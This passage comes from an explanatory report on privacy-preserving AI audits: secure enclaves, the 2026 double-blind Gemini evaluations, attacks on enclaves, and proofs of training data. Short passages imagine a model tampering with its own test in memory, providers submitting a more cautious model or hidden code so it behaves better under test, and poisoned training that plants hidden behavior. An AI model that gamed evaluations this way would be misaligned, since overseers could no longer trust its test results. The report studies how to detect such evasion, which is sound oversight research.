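5. The enclave shuts down.

The reports go into a *transparency log*, a public record designed so that nobody can change or remove an entry without being detected. The signature in step 4 of the paper's pseudocode covers only the hashes, although according to the text the report also covers the result. A working system would have to sign the result too, or whoever runs the machine could change it before it reached the log.

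A user who later wants to check the deployed model uses a second enclave. It downloads the audit report, hashes the model the provider loads, and will not run if the hash doesn't match the one in the report. The user sends an encrypted question and receives an answer with a new report linking the model, question, answer and audit score. If the answer reveals a fault that the audit missed, the user can show the report to a regulator. The Cambridge team suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use such reports in court to prove which model was driving.

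The bank has to read its customers' applications, so it cannot let them send encrypted questions. But it could run its lending model in an enclave and keep a report for every decision. Bicakci's design, built for public agencies that use AI to help score grant proposals, would suit appeals. Its signed record includes hashes of the original submission and the version that the model read. A refused borrower could use such a record to check whether the bank had altered the application before the model read it.

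### The prototype with Llama 3.1

The Cambridge team built the system on Nitro Enclaves in Amazon's cloud. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is slightly larger than the bank's model, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory.

The team ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains users' messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, the team also ran the compressed model without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, and a version with 16 bits per weight on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor (GPU).

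| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost 48 times as much per token. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor, without an enclave, to the GPU. Most of the slowdown came from the prototype's inability to use a GPU, since removing the enclave made the same cores only 11% faster. The enclave doubled the cost mostly because the team had to rent a larger machine and leave half of its cores outside the enclave.

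The lower accuracy comes partly from the compression and partly from how the model formats its answers. Excluding replies that the scoring program could not read raises the enclave's MMLU score to 57.4%. With 500 questions, the 1.2-point difference between the first two columns could easily be due to chance.

If a provider needs to compress a model before testing, an enclave can compress it and publish a report linking the hashes of the two versions. The report proves that the smaller model came from the original, but not that it makes the same mistakes. If the bank's gap is 4 points and the limit is 5, compression could plausibly change the audit result, so the bank should submit the version it uses for lending.

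The bank's test uses 10,600 applications of 500 tokens each, or 5.3 million tokens in total. At the prototype's speed, one enclave would need about 33 days, at a cost of about $307. Thirty-three enclaves could finish in a day for the same price. The actual time and cost would probably be lower, because reading text is usually faster than generating it. The Cambridge team expects that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

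### What a curious regulator could still learn

The regulator sees the hashes, the code it has approved and the score, but not the weights or the individual decisions. The architecture can stay hidden too, because the provider can supply its own model code and run it in the sandbox. By contrast, ZKAUDIT and the protocol of Segal and colleagues reveal the architecture.

The bank never sees the test applicants, so the regulator can reuse them at twenty banks. This is a substantial advantage over commit-sample-prove, which needs a new set of applicants for each audit.

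But the design also encrypts the audit code, so a provider may be giving its model to a program it hasn't read. As in a zero-knowledge audit, the program's output could contain the provider's secrets. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it is meant to let the result out.

The bank should therefore insist on reading the code, even if the test data stay secret. The published software image could also limit the size of the result. Even with a 64-bit result, extracting the whole model would take 1.75 billion runs, and the bank can count them because it must upload its model for each one.

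Because the test data are secret, a regulator could also fill each group with copies of one applicant, as in Segal and colleagues' scheme. The bank cannot check for copies itself, but the approved code could reject duplicates and require a minimum group size. These checks are easy to add to an ordinary program.

Duddu and He point out that running a language model inside an enclave is not enough to protect sensitive inputs, because the model can repeat them in its answers. The risk would be greater if the regulator asked for a chatbot's full replies instead of a score.

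### Trusting a manufacturer or trusting mathematics

To rely on an enclave report, the regulator has to trust the chip maker that vouches for the machine. Anyone who obtained the right signing keys could produce a valid report for software that never ran. The regulator also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the machine. With a zero-knowledge proof, cheating would mean solving a mathematical problem that nobody is known to be able to solve, so the proof remains valid even if the bank made it on a computer that it fully controls.

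A flaw in a proof system's soundness could let the bank pass with an unfair model, but the weights would stay on the bank's own machines. A broken enclave could produce a false certificate and also leak the model, and the bank could not undo the leak.

Security reviews can provide some basis for trusting a chip maker. According to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*, Google's cloud security team and Intel's own researchers spent five months in 2025 examining Intel's enclave technology, and Intel patched five vulnerabilities. Such a review makes mistakes less likely, but anyone using the technology still has to trust Intel. The prototype requires even more trust in a single company, because Amazon supplies the secure hardware and also runs the data center.

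*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same audit on enclaves from several makers and letting each party choose which report to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but the bank would have to send its weights to every enclave, and a weakness in any one of them could leak the weights. The bank should therefore choose a single enclave if secrecy is its priority, though a regulator mainly concerned with the reliability of the result should ask for several.

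In April 2026, Bicakci judged that zero-knowledge proofs required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve has since weakened that argument, but enclaves are still more flexible because they can run almost any program. A regulator could therefore follow up on a surprising result without waiting for experts to design a new circuit.

Neither method makes a bad test good. As Bicakci puts it, an enclave report does not certify that the model "made a good decision".

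### Weaknesses found in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break the protection of current Intel and AMD enclaves. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also undermined the attestation reports of Nvidia's protected GPUs, which rely on an enclave in the main processor. This directly affects AI audits because GPU enclaves are expected to fix the prototype's slowness.

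Intel and AMD did not promise a fix. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves' protections do not cover such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an update to the processor's internal code cannot fix the underlying weakness. AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated policy, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different attack that needs physical access.

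The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another cheap physical attack, which needs only brief access to the machine. Other weaknesses can be exploited without touching the hardware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers disclosed in November 2026 that whoever controlled the basic software of certain AMD servers could read enclave data and forge reports. AMD scheduled its fixes for server processors between August and December.

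A regulator can refuse reports from unpatched machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a notice about an earlier flaw, lists the version values that appear in reports from patched machines. The regulator has to keep its list of acceptable versions current, and a certificate issued before a patch may be worth rechecking.

The other 2026 problem concerns the connection between the user and the enclave. An ordinary secure connection identifies the other party but not the software it runs, as Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*. Engineers had therefore combined secure connections with enclave reports. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a user could check a genuine report and still send data (in the bank's case, its model) to a different, compromised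 machine. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

The affected products included Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, and Contrast, a tool from the German company Edgeless Systems. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists the affected versions of Contrast. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), records three responses in July 2026: an industry consortium's vulnerable code was archived, a vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn by its authors, and Edgeless published a security advisory. An IETF working group is now writing a replacement with the help of formal verification,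 in which software checks a protocol's logic. SC Media reports that researchers and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, still question whether enclaves can free European users from dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Whose building?

Hardware makers designed enclaves for customers who distrust their cloud company's software but can usually assume that nobody is physically tampering with the server. That assumption may not hold in an audit, because one of the two parties could be hosting the machine.

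If the enclave is in the bank's building, the weights face little new danger, since the bank already holds them. The risk falls on the regulator, because a bank that could break the enclave could read the test data and forge a passing score. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, covers this threat of a company that subverts reports or lies about which model it runs. The survey finds no available mechanism adequate against a highly capable state in that position.

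If the enclave is in the regulator's building, the bank takes the risk. An honest-but-curious regulator would follow the protocol and not open the machine, but it could record the encrypted model as it arrived and keep the recording for years. The prototype encrypts its keys with a method that a large quantum computer could break, so the regulator might eventually be able to decrypt the model. The Cambridge team notes that real systems may choose encryption designed to resist such computers, and a bank that sends its model to a regulator's machine should require it.

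A stolen model is harder to remedy than a forged score, because the bank cannot recall the model, while a regulator that discovers the forgery can repeat the test elsewhere. This is a good reason not to give the regulator the machine. However, if the bank can open the enclave unobserved, the regulator should not rely on its results alone. The regulator could accept an enclave in a locked cabinet if it controls the seals and cameras, and check some results by other means.

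Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for checking AI should make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This standard is realistic for a bank, which could lose its license if it were caught tampering. It is less reassuring for protecting the model's weights, because a broken seal reveals a theft only after it has happened.

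For most companies, the best place for the machine is probably a data center run by a third party with no stake in the audit's result. Its staff could still attack the machine, but they have less reason to, and a contract can require them to log every visit. The parties should also confirm which machine produced the report, since a report from approved software does not show where the machine is. Two governments would find it harder to agree on a host, and either might distrust a chip maker based in the other's country.

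### Larger models and commercial services

The bank's 14 GB model fits on one GPU, but frontier models do not. Llama 4 Maverick's weights take up about 800 GB at two bytes per weight, slightly more than the combined memory of ten 80 GB Nvidia H100s.

According to a timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk, the H100, Nvidia's first GPU with enclave protection, dates from 2023, and in May 2025 Google announced protected machines with H100s for use in clusters. Separately protected machines in a cluster have to encrypt the data that pass between them, which is more complicated than running a model in a single enclave. In June 2025, the Cambridge team still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation. Nvidia has since extended protection to the links between GPUs, and in January 2026 it announced a system that protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Hardware is therefore becoming less of an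 obstacle to testing the largest models, although each added component must also be trusted.

Duddu and He say that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services offer the hardware needed to run large models in enclaves. Some companies also provide *attested inference*, which lets users check the software that answers them. Bicakci says that Microsoft's Azure service publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, and that Anthropic has published its own technical approach. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing use related methods to protect the data of people who use their AI features.

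These services mainly protect users from the company that runs the machine. An audit also has to protect the model from the auditor and the test from the provider. Evaluators tried this with Google's Gemini in 2026. Enclaves can also help check how a developer trained a model, but a report on a finished model contains no information about its training data.

### The bank's test in an enclave

The bank and the regulator could rent a GPU enclave in a third party's data center, compile the same published audit code, and each check the enclave's report before uploading anything. The regulator would see the hash of the bank's model and whether the gap was below 5 points. It could not copy the model or learn individual decisions unless the code allowed it or someone broke the enclave's security.

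The bank has to trust the chip maker, the data center's staff and the experts who read the audit code. The regulator has to trust them too, because a failure in the enclave could also produce a false result, but it doesn't need to trust the bank's own computers during the test. To confirm that the bank lends with the tested model, the regulator would also need reports from the lending system or a visit to compare the hashes.

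## The 2026 double-blind evaluations of Gemini

The Cambridge prototype ran a public model on public benchmarks, so neither side had anything secret to protect. In the summer of 2026, Google let two outside evaluators test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside an enclave, using questions that Google was not supposed to see. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *double-blind evaluation*, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the provider never sees the questions. The threat model is that either side may try to learn the other's secrets.

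### Secrets on both sides

An evaluator who uses a provider's ordinary interface sends every question in readable form. Even if the provider does not deliberately train its next model on the questions, a forgotten log of them could end up in the training data. Trask and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) as strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models, although MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that "half" is Trask and colleagues' interpretation of that paper.

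Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Each party has a set P of information that it wants to keep private and a set R of information that it requires from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, they have a *mutual privacy problem* if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

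or, in words, if each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The regulator needs to test the bank's weights, which the bank wants to hide. The bank has no direct need to see the regulator's test applicants, but it does need assurance that the regulator is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the test, which reveals the applicants.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, the usual arrangements in early 2025 protected only the provider. Some companies promised certain customers not to keep records of their queries, but it was unclear whether evaluators got this promise or could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Proposals for zero-knowledge audits, including ZKAUDIT, also left the evaluator unprotected, because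 they assumed that the provider could see the whole test.

Evaluators were also in a poor position to ask for more, since a provider that disliked their terms could decline. MINT Research reports that Illinois has since adopted a law that will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. However, Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could significantly compromise the security of the models.

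### The case against secret tests

One objection to secret test questions is that outsiders cannot judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling, but reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators and that only the more sensitive tests need to stay secret. An evaluator can also publish a sample, so that readers can judge the style of the questions while the rest stay hidden. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has released 1,200 of the more than 24,000 prompts in its safety benchmark AILuminate.

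Providers also know their own models best and could help evaluators who shared their plans. After METR, then called ARC, tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators sometimes rediscover what the provider already knows. That seems right for checking a provider's claims, but less convincing for finding unknown dangers, where missing one could be worse than losing some independence.

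A provider that fails will also want to know which questions it got wrong. A bank accused of unfair lending could reasonably demand to see the evidence, and a court might agree.

The word "necessary" in the paper's title is a little too strong. Luck and colleagues' commit-sample-prove protocol gives reliable results even though the provider sees the test data, but it requires new test cases for every audit. Mutual privacy therefore matters most for questions that an evaluator wants to reuse or that are dangerous in themselves, such as detailed questions about weapons.

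### A rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used only public material. GPT-2, an old language model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's secret questions.

Each organization kept its files on its own servers and offered the other a *mock*, an invented version in the same format. The mocks let a researcher write the test code without seeing the real files. Once both organizations had approved the code, they sent the files to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Microsoft and Nvidia, which were not parties to the test, ran the services that checked the enclave's reports.

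Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, timed the whole process at 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which most companies with a secret model would not accept. Bucknall and colleagues criticized the trial for this and for covering only benchmark questions.

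### Seven steps

For the Gemini tests, the parties used OpenMined's program PySyft to manage the exchange. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The provider gathers its weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them launches and pays for a GPU enclave. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
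3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock for the other to work with.
5. Each uploads its secret files and its code, hiding any passages of code that it doesn't want the other to read.
6. Each reviews the visible parts of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they chose beforehand.

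The secret files enter the enclave before anyone approves the code, so both sides rely on PySyft not to run code that either has rejected. In 2024, the files moved only after approval, which seems safer.

### How to approve code you cannot read

If both sides can read the whole program, they only have to confirm that the enclave is running it. An AI test is harder to verify because the programs may be secret. Google's code for running Gemini could reveal how the model works, and an evaluator's grading code could reveal what the evaluator is looking for. If each side hides part of its code, neither can be sure that its own secrets won't be leaked by the other's hidden code.

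Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking programs into smaller and smaller pieces. Even a secret program consists largely of ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, found in free software libraries like PyTorch. Some functions in these libraries can send data over a network, but the ones that add numbers can't. The parties agree on an *allow-list* of functions that keep data inside the enclave, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages call only those. The evaluator can then approve code it hasn't fully read, because the hidden passages can't send its questions out of the enclave.

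This is a clever solution, but it doesn't rule out deceptive hidden code. Hidden code made entirely of additions and multiplications could still make a model answer more cautiously than it normally would.

As in the Cambridge design, the evaluator's code could also copy some of the weights into the result. The method requires the evaluator's allow-list to exclude functions that leak intellectual property, but a programmer can leak a secret by combining functions that are harmless on their own. The provider therefore still needs to limit the size of the result.

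### The two tests

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test. AVERI is a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The test used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100.

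Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The technical report gives few other details of this second test.

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded Gemini's full answers. This gave AVERI more than the general design would, since the technical report's diagram shows the enclave sending the evaluator only aggregate results. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers in either test. A curious evaluator therefore got much the same information as an ordinary customer, but the provider couldn't check its queries for attempts to copy the model, as companies normally do.

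MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, but that nobody published a safety score from either test. The public learned that the method had worked but not how Gemini had performed. AVERI took no payment for the test, although it accepts free AI model credits from Google DeepMind and several other companies. Half of the technical report's thirty authors are affiliated with Google, and the other first-hand accounts also come from participants.

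### What Google still controlled

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report is more careful and concedes several weaknesses.

Most importantly, Google did not run Gemini entirely on open-source components, which would have taken too much engineering work, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it. In the 2024 trial, both sides had approved all the code, but this revealed the architecture. Google kept more of its code secret, but only by leaving some of it outside the check meant to make hidden code safe. The program that served the model communicated with the rest of the enclave through local connections, which is reassuring but does not prove that the unchecked code could not use a network.

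AVERI also could not fully verify the operating system inside the enclave. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can compile the source and get an identical file.

Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the enclave report, so AVERI had to rely partly on the company it was testing to confirm that the right software was running. In the design that Trask and colleagues recommend, each party checks the chip maker's signature itself, without relying on a central service.

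Google also owned the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against the user, but here Google was both the cloud company and the provider. The physical attacks that researchers demonstrated in October 2025 required only access to the machine, not the chip maker's help.

A distrustful regulator in AVERI's place could have relied on the test in some respects but not others:

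| Concern | If Google followed the procedure | If Google was willing to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Google reads the prompts | The enclave kept them from Google | Unchecked code or physical access might have exposed them |
| The enclave runs different software | The report was accurate | Google's services could have vouched for the wrong software |
| Google submits a special version of Gemini | The regulator tested the agreed model | The technical report describes no comparison with the public version |
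| The evaluator obtains the weights | They stayed in Google's cloud | Google had no reason to leak its own model |

The regulator would have good grounds to believe that Google had not logged the prompts by accident. This assurance is better than a promise to keep no logs, and it is the protection that matters against an honest-but-curious provider. The regulator could not have ruled out deliberate cheating, but there is no sign that Google cheated, and doing so would have risked a scandal for very little gain.

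Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. The regulator could insist on a machine in someone else's data center and check the chip makers' signatures itself. It could also ask both the model in the enclave and the public version of Gemini the same few hundred harmless questions. Consistent differences between the answers would suggest that Google had submitted a special version.

### A small model and larger plans

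The evaluators could not inspect Gemini's activations or fine-tune it, so the pilot included no tests that need access to the weights. The model was also an easy starting point. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. By the time of the pilot it was about a year old and fit on a single GPU, so the description "frontier-class" somewhat overstates what was tested.

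The pilot showed that organizations with real secrets can agree to put them in the same enclave and get usable answers. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements and not on the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, which fits the timings from 2024.

The remaining plans are to extend the method to clusters of many GPUs and to let evaluators work with a model without learning its architecture. The 2024 trial's report warned that clusters bring a new risk, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model works. Trask and colleagues eventually want checking an enclave to be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies.

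Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tried to tamper with its own test, because the enclave's hash would no longer match the approved one. This is doubtful because the hash covers software only as it loads, so a model that altered a program already in memory would not change the hash. Stopping such a model would require separate monitoring during the test.

The term "double-blind" is open to dispute. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug, but AVERI's graders knew that they were grading Gemini, and Google knew that a test was taking place. "Mutual privacy" would be more accurate. The difference matters in practice because a developer that knows about a test could prepare a more cautious version of its model without seeing the questions. Volkswagen's software had to detect when an emissions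 test was under way, but, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, an AI developer usually knows about every test and still controls the model.

### The same test at the bank

The method would suit the bank better than it suited Google. If the bank and the regulator rented the same kind of machine from Google's cloud, Google would have no stake in the result, so its role in checking the enclave report would be much less of a problem. A credit model built on a standard open-source design would also be easier to run using only allow-listed functions.

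If the regulator received the same kind of output as AVERI, it would see all 10,600 loan decisions and the visible parts of the bank's code. It could not copy the model's weights, but it could use the decisions to build an imitation of the model, or someone could steal the decisions from it. The bank could prevent this by approving only code that counts the errors inside the enclave and releases just a pass or fail result.

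Both sides have to trust the cloud company, the chip makers and PySyft. The bank also has to trust that the regulator chose the applicants fairly, because the bank can't see them even if it fails the test. The regulator has to trust that the bank uploaded the model it uses for lending, and that no hidden code makes the model behave better during the test.

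## Checking what a model was trained on

The Gemini tests examined how a finished model behaves, which reveals little about the data it was trained on. Suppose the bank declares that it fine-tuned a public language model on 200,000 of its own loan files and nothing else. The regulator may want to know whether the bank also used records it had promised to delete, or shopping histories bought from a data broker. The regulator cannot find this out by running test applicants through the model, because two models trained on different data can make the same decisions.

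Data owners sometimes plant marked examples and look for traces of them in the finished model. According to *OVIG* (2026), these traces can show that a provider used certain data, but not that it followed the training process it declared. A zero-knowledge proof of training could show that the provider did, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes such proofs as early prototypes. The alternative that takes less computation is to keep records during training and replay parts of it later.

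### A transcript of the training run

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined *proof of training data* as a task in which a provider must convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. With high probability, the protocol should accept an honest provider and reject one that declares different data, even if the dishonest provider spends more on the forgery than on the original training.

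The provider gives the verifier a *transcript*, which contains the data, the training code and settings, and *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the AI developers it supervised. Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need less computing power.

The provider must first hash all its training data and use the hash to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one loan file would produce a completely different order. This prevents the provider from choosing convenient starting weights or inventing data afterwards that would seem to lead to the finished model.

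The main new test relies on a temporary effect of training. Just after a model has trained on an example, it predicts that example unusually well, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure the effect as

memorization = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

If the transcript is genuine, this value should usually peak at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on the example. Fabricated checkpoints lack this pattern.

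The verifier can also replay a suspicious segment of training by starting from one checkpoint, training on the declared data, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Chips introduce small numerical differences, so the verifier accepts a gap that is small relative to how much the weights changed during the segment.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They estimated that testing 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much compute as training. Replaying one of the run's 18 segments would add another 5% to 6% of the training compute.

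The tests detected a transcript that joined two different training runs and another with invented checkpoints. They also detected when a provider skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment.

Undeclared data, the regulator's main concern here, was harder to detect. The memorization test found nothing, because a verifier cannot test examples it doesn't know about. When the researchers added a lot of extra text to one segment, the weights moved unusually far and replay confirmed the fraud, but they concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. A few hundred loan files that the bank had promised to delete would probably go unnoticed. Liu and Sharma (2026) make the same criticism in *Training Witnesses*, arguing that evidence that a model learned from the declared data does not rule out other data.

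The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the provider can't fix the data in advance.

Most importantly for the bank, it would have to give the verifier its borrowers' files, its training code, the finished model and every saved checkpoint. Eighteen checkpoints of 14 GB each come to about 250 GB. A rival that obtained the transcript would get the model and learn how to build the next one. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep the material secure, and leave confidentiality to later work.

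### A cluster that both sides trust

Earlier in 2023, one of the three researchers had already outlined a way to keep the transcript from the verifier. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed running the checks on a *trusted cluster*, a group of chips with no connection to outside networks. Shavit had in mind governments that supervise companies and rival states that want to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The procedure has five steps:

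1. At random moments, built-in software on each AI chip briefly pauses it, copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage, and records a hash of the copy. The random timing prevents the owner from swapping in other weights beforehand.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run and gives the verifier only hashes of its contents.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read the recorded hashes. The owner must match each one to a declared transcript.
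4. The verifier picks segments to test, and the owner loads the real data, code and weights onto the trusted cluster. The cluster checks them against the hashes, replays the segments, and compares the results with the weights that the chips logged.
5. The cluster runs programs that check whether the training followed the rules, and reports the result.

The chip logs address the risk that an owner could declare one training run and hide another, which a transcript alone cannot rule out. For this to work, governments would also have to track who owns the chips. Assuming 10 million chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy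 Agency employed in 2021.

Smaller runs are much harder to detect. Training the bank's 7-billion-parameter model from scratch would take roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. To find a run of that size among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 13,000 of them a year. The full system therefore makes sense for frontier developers and states, while a bank's regulator might use only the transcript and the cluster.

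The verifier has to trust the cluster to calculate correctly, since a rigged one could approve any transcript, and the owner has to trust it not to leak, so it must have no outside connection and no permanent storage. Shavit suggests that a neutral third party could run it, or that the two sides could oversee it together. As with enclaves, two rival states would find it harder to agree on a host and a chip maker than a bank and its regulator would. The cluster also needs chips similar to the owner's to replay the training closely enough.

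States also have more ways to cheat. A government could press its chip maker to make chips whose logging can be turned off, or spread one training run across several companies so that each contributes only a few chips. Shavit expects a well-equipped owner to be able to defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage. Owners that don't want inspectors in their data centers could send the selected chips to a neutral site. The START treaties offer a precedent, as Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in exchange for the same assurance about American ones.

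If the cluster works as intended, a curious verifier learns little beyond whether the owner followed the rules. As in ZKAUDIT, each loan record would need its own random string before hashing, or the verifier could use the hashes to identify borrowers.

The programs that run on the cluster could also leak secrets. Shavit notes that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, to make transcripts harder to fake. But the owner would then face the same risk as with audit code it hasn't read, so the two sides would need to limit the output of each secret test to pass or fail and cap the number of tests.

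Nobody had a provably secure way to test a transcript in 2023, and Shavit left that problem to future research.

### Replay inside an enclave

A secure enclave can replace the trusted cluster. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune its secret model on their data. The customer already knows the data but must not see the weights. If the bank bought its credit model this way, it could use AFTUNE to check that the supplier had trained only on the bank's loan files.

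The enclaves that Jin and colleagues used cannot hold a large model during training. AFTUNE therefore divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company trains on ordinary GPUs, saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, and sends the customer hashes of those numbers. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave replays them.

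The weights at the end of one block must match those at the start of the next, so the company cannot train on other data between blocks. Any such training would have to happen within a block, and replaying that block would reveal it.

Larger blocks reduce the cost of record-keeping but take longer to check. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, close to the size of the bank's model, Jin and colleagues measured:

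| Block size | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to replay one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

At the middle setting, records for 200,000 loan files of similar length would fill about 14 terabytes, a thousand times the size of the bank's model. Storing that much data is a nuisance for one fine-tuning run, but keeping such records for years would be expensive.

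The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. If the verifier replays a fraction π of the relevant blocks and the provider has tampered with k of them, the chance of detection is about

1 − (1 − π)^k

Jin and colleagues consider an earlier attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 blocks. Replaying a tenth of the blocks where data enter the model would have a 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90% chance of detecting the attack. If the provider cheats in only one block, the chance falls to 10%, so a verifier worried about a few deleted records would have to replay nearly every block.

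The provider must not know in advance which blocks the verifier will choose. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend running the checks only after training has finished, because a provider that watched early checks could learn which parts the verifier tended to skip.

Like Choi and colleagues' replays, the enclave has to tolerate small numerical differences, so a provider might try to hide tampering within the permitted margin. In the experiments, planting hidden behavior required changes to the weights that were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. The margin was less safe for checking a model's individual answers, because with 16-bit numbers a harmful change could be as small as a rounding error. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for those checks.

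AFTUNE starts from a base model whose hash the provider has published, so it gives no information about the data used to train that model. It also assumes that nobody can break the enclave, which runs on the provider's side. The physical attacks of October 2025 make that a substantial assumption.

A regulator should not see the borrowers' files, so the design would need one change. The enclave would have to read the files and check them against the bank's earlier commitment.

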